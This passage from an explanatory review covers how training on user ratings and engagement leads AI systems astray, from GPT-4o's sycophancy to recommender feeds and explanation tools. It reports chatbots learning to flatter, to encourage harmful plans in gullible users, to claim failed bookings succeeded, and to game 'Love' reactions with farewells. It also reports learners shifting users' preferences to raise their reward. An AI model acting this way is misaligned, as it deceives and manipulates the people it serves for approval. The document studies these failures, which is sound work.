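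### What later reporting added

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, published in *The New York Times*. They report that engineers built many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful for A/B testing. Users preferred the answers of one version, called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

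The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If they are right, OpenAI had identified the problem fairly specifically before the launch and chose to trust its metrics instead.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the teams who examined HH concluded that training had put too much weight on conversations that users liked, which is a simpler explanation than OpenAI's list of interacting changes. User approval would have had some influence even without ratings in the reward, because choosing the version that users like best out of several is a mild form of the best-of-n sampling that Gao and colleagues studied.

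The rollback didn't remove the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at maths, science and coding than the one before it.

Besides thumbs ratings, OpenAI trained its models on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT asked for millions of times a day. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to this training. Prerelease versions trained heavily on such signals showed little improvement in OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning, even though people liked the model more.

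By its own measurements, OpenAI has since reduced sycophancy considerably. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported in October 2026 that the share of sycophantic answers in targeted tests had fallen from 14.5 percent for GPT-4o to under 6 percent for its successor, GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users.

Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users were still using GPT-4o every day shortly before OpenAI retired it in February 2026, and that some were deeply attached to it. These users had been satisfied for a long time, so giving more weight to long-term satisfaction might not have steered training away from the behaviour they liked.

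### Simulated users who reward bad answers

Williams and colleagues used simulated users to test how far training on ratings could push a chatbot toward manipulation, because repeatedly releasing manipulative chatbots to real people would be costly and possibly unethical. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current model and trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated ones.

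They built four environments, and in each of them a bad answer could earn a good rating:

| Environment | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the dangers |
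| Political questions | A question gives away the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, though some of its action advice was an exception. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as training continued. In the booking environment, the model developed the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues had predicted, because users could not see the error and rated the lie highly.

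In these first experiments, every simulated user gave exploitable feedback. That is plausible when a booking error is hidden, but many people who seek a therapist's help would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users in the therapy conversations reward good advice. A small group still rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

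Even when only 2 percent of users were gullible, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions no longer revealed who was gullible. The model only needs a cue that tends to accompany exploitable ratings.

Suppose 70 percent of ordinary users approve of honest advice and 40 percent approve of encouragement, while among exploitable users the rates are 30 and 90 percent. Training on these ratings would favour a model that gives honest advice to ordinary users and encouragement to exploitable ones.

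| Policy | Ordinary users (98%) | Exploitable users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% | 30% | 69.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 40% | 90% | 41.0% |
| Encourages only exploitable users | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

A learner that can tell users apart maximizes its reward by harming 2 percent of them. Without that ability it would stay honest, because encouraging everyone would sharply reduce the reward. The harmed users' approval also triples, so breaking the ratings down by group would make the policy look even better.

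### Fixes that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training data into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75 percent of the total. But it raised the models' scores on safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

The researchers then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in several environments. In therapy talk and political questions, GPT-4o-mini caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.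 GPT-4o-mini often missed this subtler behaviour.

Removing a conversation does not penalise the model for it, and Composer exploited the same gap with broken tool calls. Williams and colleagues therefore also tried using the removed conversations as negative examples, much as Cursor did, but this was not clearly better than the other versions of the filter. Cursor's software could reliably recognise an invalid tool call, whereas a reviewer can penalise only the manipulation it recognises.

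Scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often did not change, even for the most harmful models. When only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations like those used in training, because general test questions may not contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

The researchers chose situations where they expected harmful behaviour and wrote the prompts that made simulated users reward it. They concede that the action advice setup is unrealistic. The experiments therefore can't show how often real ratings would produce such behaviour, but they do show that a simple training method can produce it and that feedback from a small group of users is enough. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

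### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta ran similar training with real feedback. They used the heart emoji, or "Love reaction", that people can attach to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1 percent of answers receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart, then used its score to train a 70-billion-parameter language model.

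The heart score was one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. The researchers varied the weight on the heart score, then compared three versions in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
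| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent gain means about 128 hearts per 100,000 answers instead of 100. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 percent. Both versions scored worse on safety than the baseline. The main change the researchers noticed was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

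The goodbyes were a form of specification gaming. People often leave a heart when a pleasant conversation ends, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The farewell was mostly a sign that the conversation had gone well, but the model learned to produce farewells. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when a user's message was unclear. The moderate version didn't repeat its goodbyes, but in one example it answered a greeting by ending the conversation. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

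A reward model that predicts hearts more accurately would not necessarily fix this. The existing model's average score already had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests of ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The researchers had not trained those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation could weaken under optimisation, but hearts did rise in the live test of the version they trained to earn them. The larger gap was between hearts and helpfulness. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, because people seldom leave a heart on a refusal.

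Han and colleagues limited the gaming by giving hearts a lower weight in the reward. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer scores well on helpfulness. In a weighted sum, a high enough score for hearts can make up for an unhelpful answer. A minimum helpfulness score would prevent this.

### A rising average and a badly served minority

These results predict that a system trained on ratings can raise its average rating while serving some users badly. Those users may be too few to affect the average, or may give high ratings themselves.

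Real ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude fit this prediction. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) used automated tools to look for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions in ways that conflict with their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

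Some people later regretted what they had done with Claude's help, such as sending personal messages that Claude drafted and then feeling that the words weren't really theirs. But Sharma and colleagues could rarely see what happened after a conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. They also note that the high ratings could reflect a genuine wish to defer to the chatbot. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

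A second reward for good behaviour may not offset such ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a type of reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

Averages can also hide problems concentrated in certain topics. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25 percent for conversations about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality.

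The most vulnerable group may be even smaller. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users after GPT-5's release, equivalent to 560,000 people. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. If these people rated answers as often as everyone else and all switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, overall approval would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. The pattern in Claude's ratings suggests that many would not switch.

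### What ratings are good for

Ratings can still reveal failures that other tests miss. OpenAI added the thumbs signal because it is often useful, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the GPT-4o case, users' reactions helped the company recognise, within days of the launch, a problem that its own evaluations had missed.

Users also know things that annotators don't. Han and colleagues point out that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of the people using the product. People who gave hearts or thumbs-up on their first day were more likely to still be using Meta AI in the second week, and people who gave thumbs-down were less likely to. This suggests that the ratings are more than passing whims, although continued use is also only a proxy for benefit.

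Developers can use user feedback without training the model to seek approval. Han and colleagues propose using their reward model to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new default model made 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. In such a test, complaints only determine which conversations are included, and the developer can check the facts separately.

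A test set built from complaints will contain few examples of successful flattery, because people rarely complain about answers that please them. To find such examples, a developer has to sample conversations that users liked or did not rate, and have someone other than the user judge the answers.

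## Learners that change the behaviour they are scored on

In the failures described so far, the learner adapted to users who stayed much the same. But a system that learns in live use can also change how its users behave, and their new behaviour then determines its later rewards. Data collected in advance can't react to a learner in this way, and a simulated user reacts only as its designers specified.

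A system can also raise its reward by driving users away, without changing anyone's tastes. Suppose a website is rewarded for fast responses and lets some pages become very slow. Visitors who land on those pages leave, and the drop in traffic lets the site respond faster to everyone else, which increases its reward.

### A two-step example

Suppose a news app shows a user one item today and one tomorrow, and earns a reward of 1 for each click. The user clicks on a long news report 50 percent of the time and on celebrity gossip 40 percent of the time. Seeing gossip today raises the chance of a click on gossip tomorrow to 80 percent, while seeing a report changes nothing.

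| Shown today | Expected clicks today | Best item tomorrow | Expected clicks tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.5 | Report | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gossip | 0.4 | Gossip | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A learner that plans over both days shows gossip today. It gives up a tenth of a click now to gain three tenths tomorrow, which is worthwhile if the discount factor γ is above one third. A myopic learner, which maximises only the next click, shows the report and has no incentive to give the user a taste for gossip.

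A myopic learner may still change the user's taste. If the user had started with a 55 percent chance of clicking on gossip, the learner would have shown gossip because it was the best choice that day, and the user's taste would have shifted as a by-product. Exploration can have the same effect. If a learner tries gossip once, gossip will get more clicks than reports the next day, and the learner will keep showing it.

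The click data can't show whether the shift was bad, since the user may have found something they enjoy. In other cases the shift clearly benefits the system, as when a booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained talked simulated users out of trips it couldn't book.

### Incentives that stay hidden until the training changes

One apparent solution is to keep learners myopic. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests how reliable this is. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's input data caused by its own behaviour. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it.

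Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both would do better if both cooperated. Here the agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent should maximise only the current reward and defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test because it gives up current reward for future reward.

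Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed the test. Many agents failed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements, although the reward was the same throughout.

Krueger and colleagues identified two likely causes. When several steps pass between replacements, the benefits of cooperating arrive in time to count in the comparison. Agents also failed when replacement happened after every step. In that case, an agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous step, so it scores well because of that earlier choice and gets copied.

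This correlation can mislead a learner even without selection between agents. The researchers tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values, with γ at 0 and random exploration 10 percent of the time. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. It had mostly tried cooperating right after it had cooperated, when the reward is 0, and defecting right after it had defected, when the reward is −0.5, so cooperation looked better than it was.

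The researchers tried to fix this with context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits the next learner. This cut failures to nearly the rate seen in ordinary learners, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

It didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much they liked what they saw. This design guaranteed that even ordinary learners would change the users. Population-based training improved the recommender's click predictions, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, it caused larger shifts only when accuracy was above 60 percent, which suggests that only fairly capable learners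 could exploit the incentive.

Developers of many live products also select between trained models. A ranking model may be trained only to predict the next click, but its developers choose between versions using A/B tests that last days or weeks. OpenAI, for example, looked at whether ChatGPT users returned daily. If each user stays with one version during the test, a version that makes its users easier to please scores better as a result. The company may then select for changes in taste that no individual model was trained to cause.

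### Estimating a shift before release

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting how a new recommender would change users' preferences before anyone uses it. They train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose. The network infers each user's current preferences and predicts how they will change, so developers can test a new recommender on simulated users first.

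Developers then need a way to tell a harmful shift from an ordinary one, because people's tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues choose reference preferences that they consider fairly safe, rather than trying to define harm, and ask how engaging the recommended items would have been to someone with those preferences. The two references are the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed, which they call natural preference shifts.

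In the news app, a user shown gossip on both days is expected to click 1.2 times. If the user's tastes had stayed the same, the expected number would be 0.8, less than the 1.0 for two reports, so the extra clicks come entirely from the change in the user's tastes.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, comparing a myopic recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to plan ahead. They also trained a planning recommender on the sum of all three scores in the table, so that it lost reward for moving users away from the references.

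| Engagement judged by | Myopic | Planning | Planning, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences users ended up with at each step | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender got the most engagement by driving users towards one narrow set of tastes. What it showed them had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but not as far. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 percent and kept users much closer to both references.

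These results used the simulator's true rules for how preferences change, which no company has for its customers. When the researchers trained the planning recommenders on the network's predictions instead, the penalty still worked. The predictions also ranked the recommenders correctly, but they overestimated the harmful one's combined score, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A developer who used a fixed pass mark instead of comparing candidates could have approved that recommender.

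Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that a planning recommender could gain by manipulating users. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often recommenders in real products could gain this way. The penalty also applies to any departure from the references, including a change of mind caused by a good article. This is why Krueger and colleagues prefer to hide the incentive to change people from the learner, which then has no incentive to keep them as they are either.

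### Learning the reward while pursuing it

Some systems also keep updating their reward function, as when a company retrains its reward model on the latest user feedback. The learner can then gain by steering these updates towards a reward that is easier to earn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows when this is possible.

In Armstrong and colleagues' running example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is the easier goal. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The researchers call such a learning process riggable.

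A process is unriggable if the learner's choice of policy makes no difference, on average, to the reward function it ends up with. This would be the case if each parent were equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, because the chance of hearing "banker" would be one half whichever parent the child asked.

Even an unriggable process can be manipulated. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it earns a reward if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and plays to lose.

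The condition that rules out both problems is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward depends only on facts about the world that the learner can discover but not change. Formally, for every history h of actions and observations,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The learner's actions can provide evidence about which environment it is in, but each environment comes with its own fixed probabilities for the reward. The child's process meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one then reveals the same fact.

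Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Riggable processes can lead to choices that are bad by any standard. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because that gives a total of 9 points and asking the father gives 1. Yet asking the father would have been better for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues proved that, for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions leads to this kind of waste.

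They also suggest a way to make any process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note in an hour's time has an incentive to write the note itself. That incentive disappears if the agent is told to maximise the reward the person would have written had the agent never been switched on, because tampering with the actual note reveals nothing about what that one would have said.

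The experiment compared a standard agent with one using this counterfactual rule in a small grid world. The mother's answer defined the correct career, each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the father was closer to the agent than the mother.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learned to do | Reward it expected | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
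| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visit the mother for an answer it could predict, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Ask the father because he is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the standard agent avoided asking because the answer would have ended its uncertainty, and while it was unsure it could count half the banker's reward.

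Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify at run time is almost certainly riggable. This is a serious problem for products that keep updating their rewards, because the updates are meant to respond to users. A company could approximate the counterfactual rule by training its reward model only on feedback from people who haven't used the current system. Those people would have to remain unaffected by that system, though, and their views would become less relevant as the product changed.

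The theory also assumes that the agent has an accurate model of how its reward is learned and uses it to plan. A simple controller may be unable to represent that process, but trial and error can still lead it to actions that happen to influence the reward updates.

### Twitter's ranking against what users say they want

If these results hold for live systems, a learner rewarded for engagement will change what its users do and then learn from the changed behaviour. Simulations can't establish that this happens in live systems, because the researchers wrote the rules for how simulated users' tastes change. Social media feeds are the best place to look for it, since they choose what people see and are scored on how people react.

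A feed can go wrong in this way only if engagement differs from what users want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured that difference on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would retweet a post, reply to it or linger on it, among other actions.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them similar tweets. The table shows how the algorithm's selection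 differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm also chose tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and these tweets left readers with a lower opinion of the other side. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm. It therefore succeeded by its own measure, even though people wanted the political tweets it chose less than the latest ones. For tweets in general, people wanted its choices slightly more than the latest ones.

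Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other. Rewarding stated preferences would therefore also have side effects, although a platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets.

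The audit captured one moment, so it shows a gap between engagement and preference but not a feedback loop. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) write in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that a loop could form through replies. They compared the values that 715 US users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those of the accounts they followed, but a correlation of −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted.

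People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but the posts they replied to were less aligned with their values, probably because some people reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If everything else counted the same as a like, replies would account for about two thirds of the weighted total. A user who argues with a post could therefore be shown more posts they disagree with. Epstein and colleagues did not test this causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

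### Field experiments on the loop itself

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a feed can change its own inputs. The study randomly assigned 4,965 US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those moved to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed. The views of those who were moved also became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations, though their party allegiance didn't change.

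The accounts people follow affect what X can show them later. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who hadn't. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the views of people who were already using it, or on whom they followed. Gauthier and colleagues think earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram may have found no political effects because people still followed the accounts they had found through them. However, the people already using X's algorithm had originally chosen a different feed from those who were switched to it, so the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

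A feedback loop requires the system to also learn from the changed behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports this in a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The organisers had not meant the campaign as training data, but it changed what users engaged with, and the recommender learned from that behaviour and reallocated their feeds. The platform became more engaging, and the effect lasted after the campaign ended.

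A feed also influences who keeps using it, as in the simulated news recommender. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, in which random posts replaced the algorithm's choices. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27 percent, mainly because people who were more interested in such posts used the platform less. When those people did see toxic posts, they engaged with them more than before.

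Experiments with alternative rankings suggest that ranking does affect political attitudes, but often only slightly. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The experiment had 9,386 participants and five alternative rankings, most designed to reduce hostility between the parties. Together, the rankings lowered a measure of that hostility by about 0.03 standard deviations. Time spent on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly. The Decoder reports a larger effect from an experiment that directly targeted hostile and antidemocratic posts in the feeds of 1,256 X users. Participants' hostility towards the other party fell when the researchers filtered out these posts and rose when they amplified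 them.

Field experiments therefore support two parts of the prediction, that feeds change what people do and that recommenders learn from the change. None of these experiments compared a planning learner with a myopic one on real users. The evidence that planning leads a system to shift people's tastes in ways that increase its reward comes only from simulations, which researchers designed so that such shifts could increase it.

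### The same loop without retraining

A language model can also be part of such a loop while its weights stay fixed. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (2025) describes many methods that use feedback to improve an agent this way. In some, the model reflects on its last attempt and tries again. In others, an evaluator comments on the output, or the system uses the feedback to rewrite the agent's instructions.

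Suppose a shop asks a language model to write social media posts that people will share. Before each new post, the software adds the earlier posts and their share counts to the prompt. A mild joke got 20 shares and a jab at a competitor got 60, so the model writes a sharper jab. The prompt doesn't include how many customers found the jab unpleasant, so nothing in the feedback discourages the next one. Meanwhile, people who enjoy the jabs start following the shop and others stop, which makes the next jab even more popular.

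The prompt's history changes the model's behaviour, as a weight update does in reinforcement learning, and it can do so within an afternoon. Cursor runs test suites on each new version of Composer before release, but here there is no new version to test. The model's weights don't change, so the shop would need to keep the prompts and posts to find out what had happened. Deleting the history would remove the examples that the model was following, but the shop would still have the audience that those posts had attracted.

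## What explanation tools show about control agents

A system that exploits its reward usually looks successful by that reward, so a developer needs some other way to notice. Explanation tools, which show people why a learned policy acts as it does, might provide one. Researchers have built many of them for control agents, which pick from a set of actions such as adding a server or moving bikes. Developers usually can't learn why an agent acts by inspecting its policy, because the policy is usually a neural network whose internal numbers mean nothing to a person. Metzger and colleagues argue that watching the agent's actions and rewards does not show why it chose those actions either. They want explanations to help developers find mistakes in the reward function.

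### One estimate per reward term

An ordinary value-based learner adds up its reward terms and learns a single action value for each action. Its developer can see that doing nothing has a value of 26.0 and adding a server 25.7, but not what makes the difference. Reward decomposition keeps the terms separate:

1. The designer splits the reward into terms, such as user satisfaction, revenue and cost.
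2. At each step the learner receives a separate reward for every term, and it learns a separate action value from each.
3. To choose, it adds up the estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

For a website like SWIM, the estimates might look like this (the numbers are made up and already include the weights):

| Action | Satisfaction | Revenue | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
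| Do nothing | 30.0 | 6.0 | −10.0 | 26.0 |
| Add a server | 30.1 | 6.4 | −10.8 | 25.7 |
| Remove a server | 29.0 | 5.8 | −9.6 | 25.2 |

The agent does nothing because the extra cost of adding a server outweighs the slight gains in satisfaction and revenue. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to present such a comparison. A reward difference explanation subtracts the rejected action's estimates from the chosen action's, which here gives −0.1 for satisfaction, −0.4 for revenue and +0.8 for cost. A minimal sufficient explanation gives only the fewest terms needed to justify the choice, in this case cost alone.

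Researchers first split rewards in this way to make learning faster. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed using the split as an explanation in 2019, according to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). The bars in such a display are a faithful breakdown of the total, as MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) proved in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*:

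Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the ordinary action value, Qᵢ is the expected future reward from term i, and wᵢ is that term's weight. The proof uses the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. It also requires every estimate to assume the same future behaviour, that of the whole policy. An earlier method estimated each term as if the agent would pursue only that term from then on. The cost estimate would then assume that the site will remove servers, while the revenue estimate would assume that it will add them, and both can't happen.

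A large term does not necessarily affect the agent's decision. In the table, satisfaction is by far the largest term, but the agent would receive most of it whatever it did. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a term's influence, meaning how much the agent's choice would shift if the term were absent. They measured influence for a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot tended to stand still. When they started the penalty at a hundredth of its normal weight and raised it gradually, the robot made more progress. In Lunar Lander, the hints about position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training, which suggested that the agent might be relying on them too much.

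So decomposition can reveal common weighting and shaping mistakes. However, the estimates are the agent's predictions and can be wrong. In Lunar Lander, the agent sometimes predicted a positive reward from the crash penalty, which is impossible. The estimates also describe only the current policy. Halving the weight on cost in the table would make adding a server the best action for now, but the bars don't show what the agent will do after retraining with the new weight.

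### Finding the moments worth inspecting

A live system makes far too many decisions for anyone to check the bars for each one. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, proposed statistics that pick out the moments a person should look at. They call these interestingness elements, and they calculate them from records of the agent's experience:

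- situations that the agent met very often or very rarely
- situations in which it nearly always took the same action, or in which its actions varied a lot
- high and low points, where the estimated value is at least as high, or as low, as in every situation that can follow
- the most likely route from a low point to a high point.

They use a standard formula to measure how much the agent's actions vary: −(Σ p ln p) / ln N, where N is the number of actions and p is the share of the time the agent took each one. The result is 0 if the agent always took the same action and 1 if it took all the actions equally often.

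To find out what people learn from such moments, Sequeira and Gervasio turned them into short video clips of agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river to reach lily pads. One of their three agents had a faulty reward. All three earned 5,000 points for reaching a lily pad, but this one lost 10,000 points for drowning, while the others lost 200. If a single jump led either to a lily pad or to drowning, jumping would be worthwhile for this agent only when the risk of drowning was below about 33 percent, compared with 96 percent under the normal penalty. The researchers also set the agent's initial estimates so that it explored less. In 2,000 test games, it never drowned and never reached a lily pad. It lost 3,604 lives to cars and the rest by running out of moves.

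The researchers analyzed answers from 77 of the 82 people they recruited. When asked where this agent spent its time, people who had watched clips of its low points gave answers very close to the truth, with a divergence of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. For people who had watched clips of its high points, the divergence was 0.60. A tool that shows only an agent's best moments can therefore mislead people about its behavior.

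The study doesn't establish whether viewers recognised the faulty reward. Viewers said where each player needed more practice, and their answers were scored against where the player lost lives. This agent lost most of its lives to cars beside the river, so a viewer who correctly noticed that it wouldn't cross the river would have been marked wrong.

### XRL-DINE and the busy website

Reward bars explain a decision but don't show which decisions are worth examining. Interestingness elements identify those decisions without explaining them. Feit and colleagues combined the two in XRL-DINE. Its dashboard shows a timeline of the website's condition, the agent's actions and the reward from each term. It marks two kinds of moment on the timeline, and a developer can select any step to see its reward bars.

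The first kind is an important interaction. XRL-DINE marks one when a term's estimates differ sharply between actions and the agent did not take the action that was best for that term. A line of text names the goal that the other action would have served better and the goal that determined the agent's choice. Feit and colleagues could not count how often the agent took each action, as Sequeira and Gervasio did, because a trained value-based agent takes its top-rated action almost every time, even when the second-best action is nearly as good. Every decision would therefore look certain.

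The second kind of moment is a high or low point, either for the whole reward or for one term. To find these points, XRL-DINE has to forecast what each action would lead to, so it trains an extra neural network on past records. The developer sets a threshold for each kind of moment. Depending on the threshold for important interactions, XRL-DINE marked anywhere from almost none to all of the decisions over 62,000 steps.

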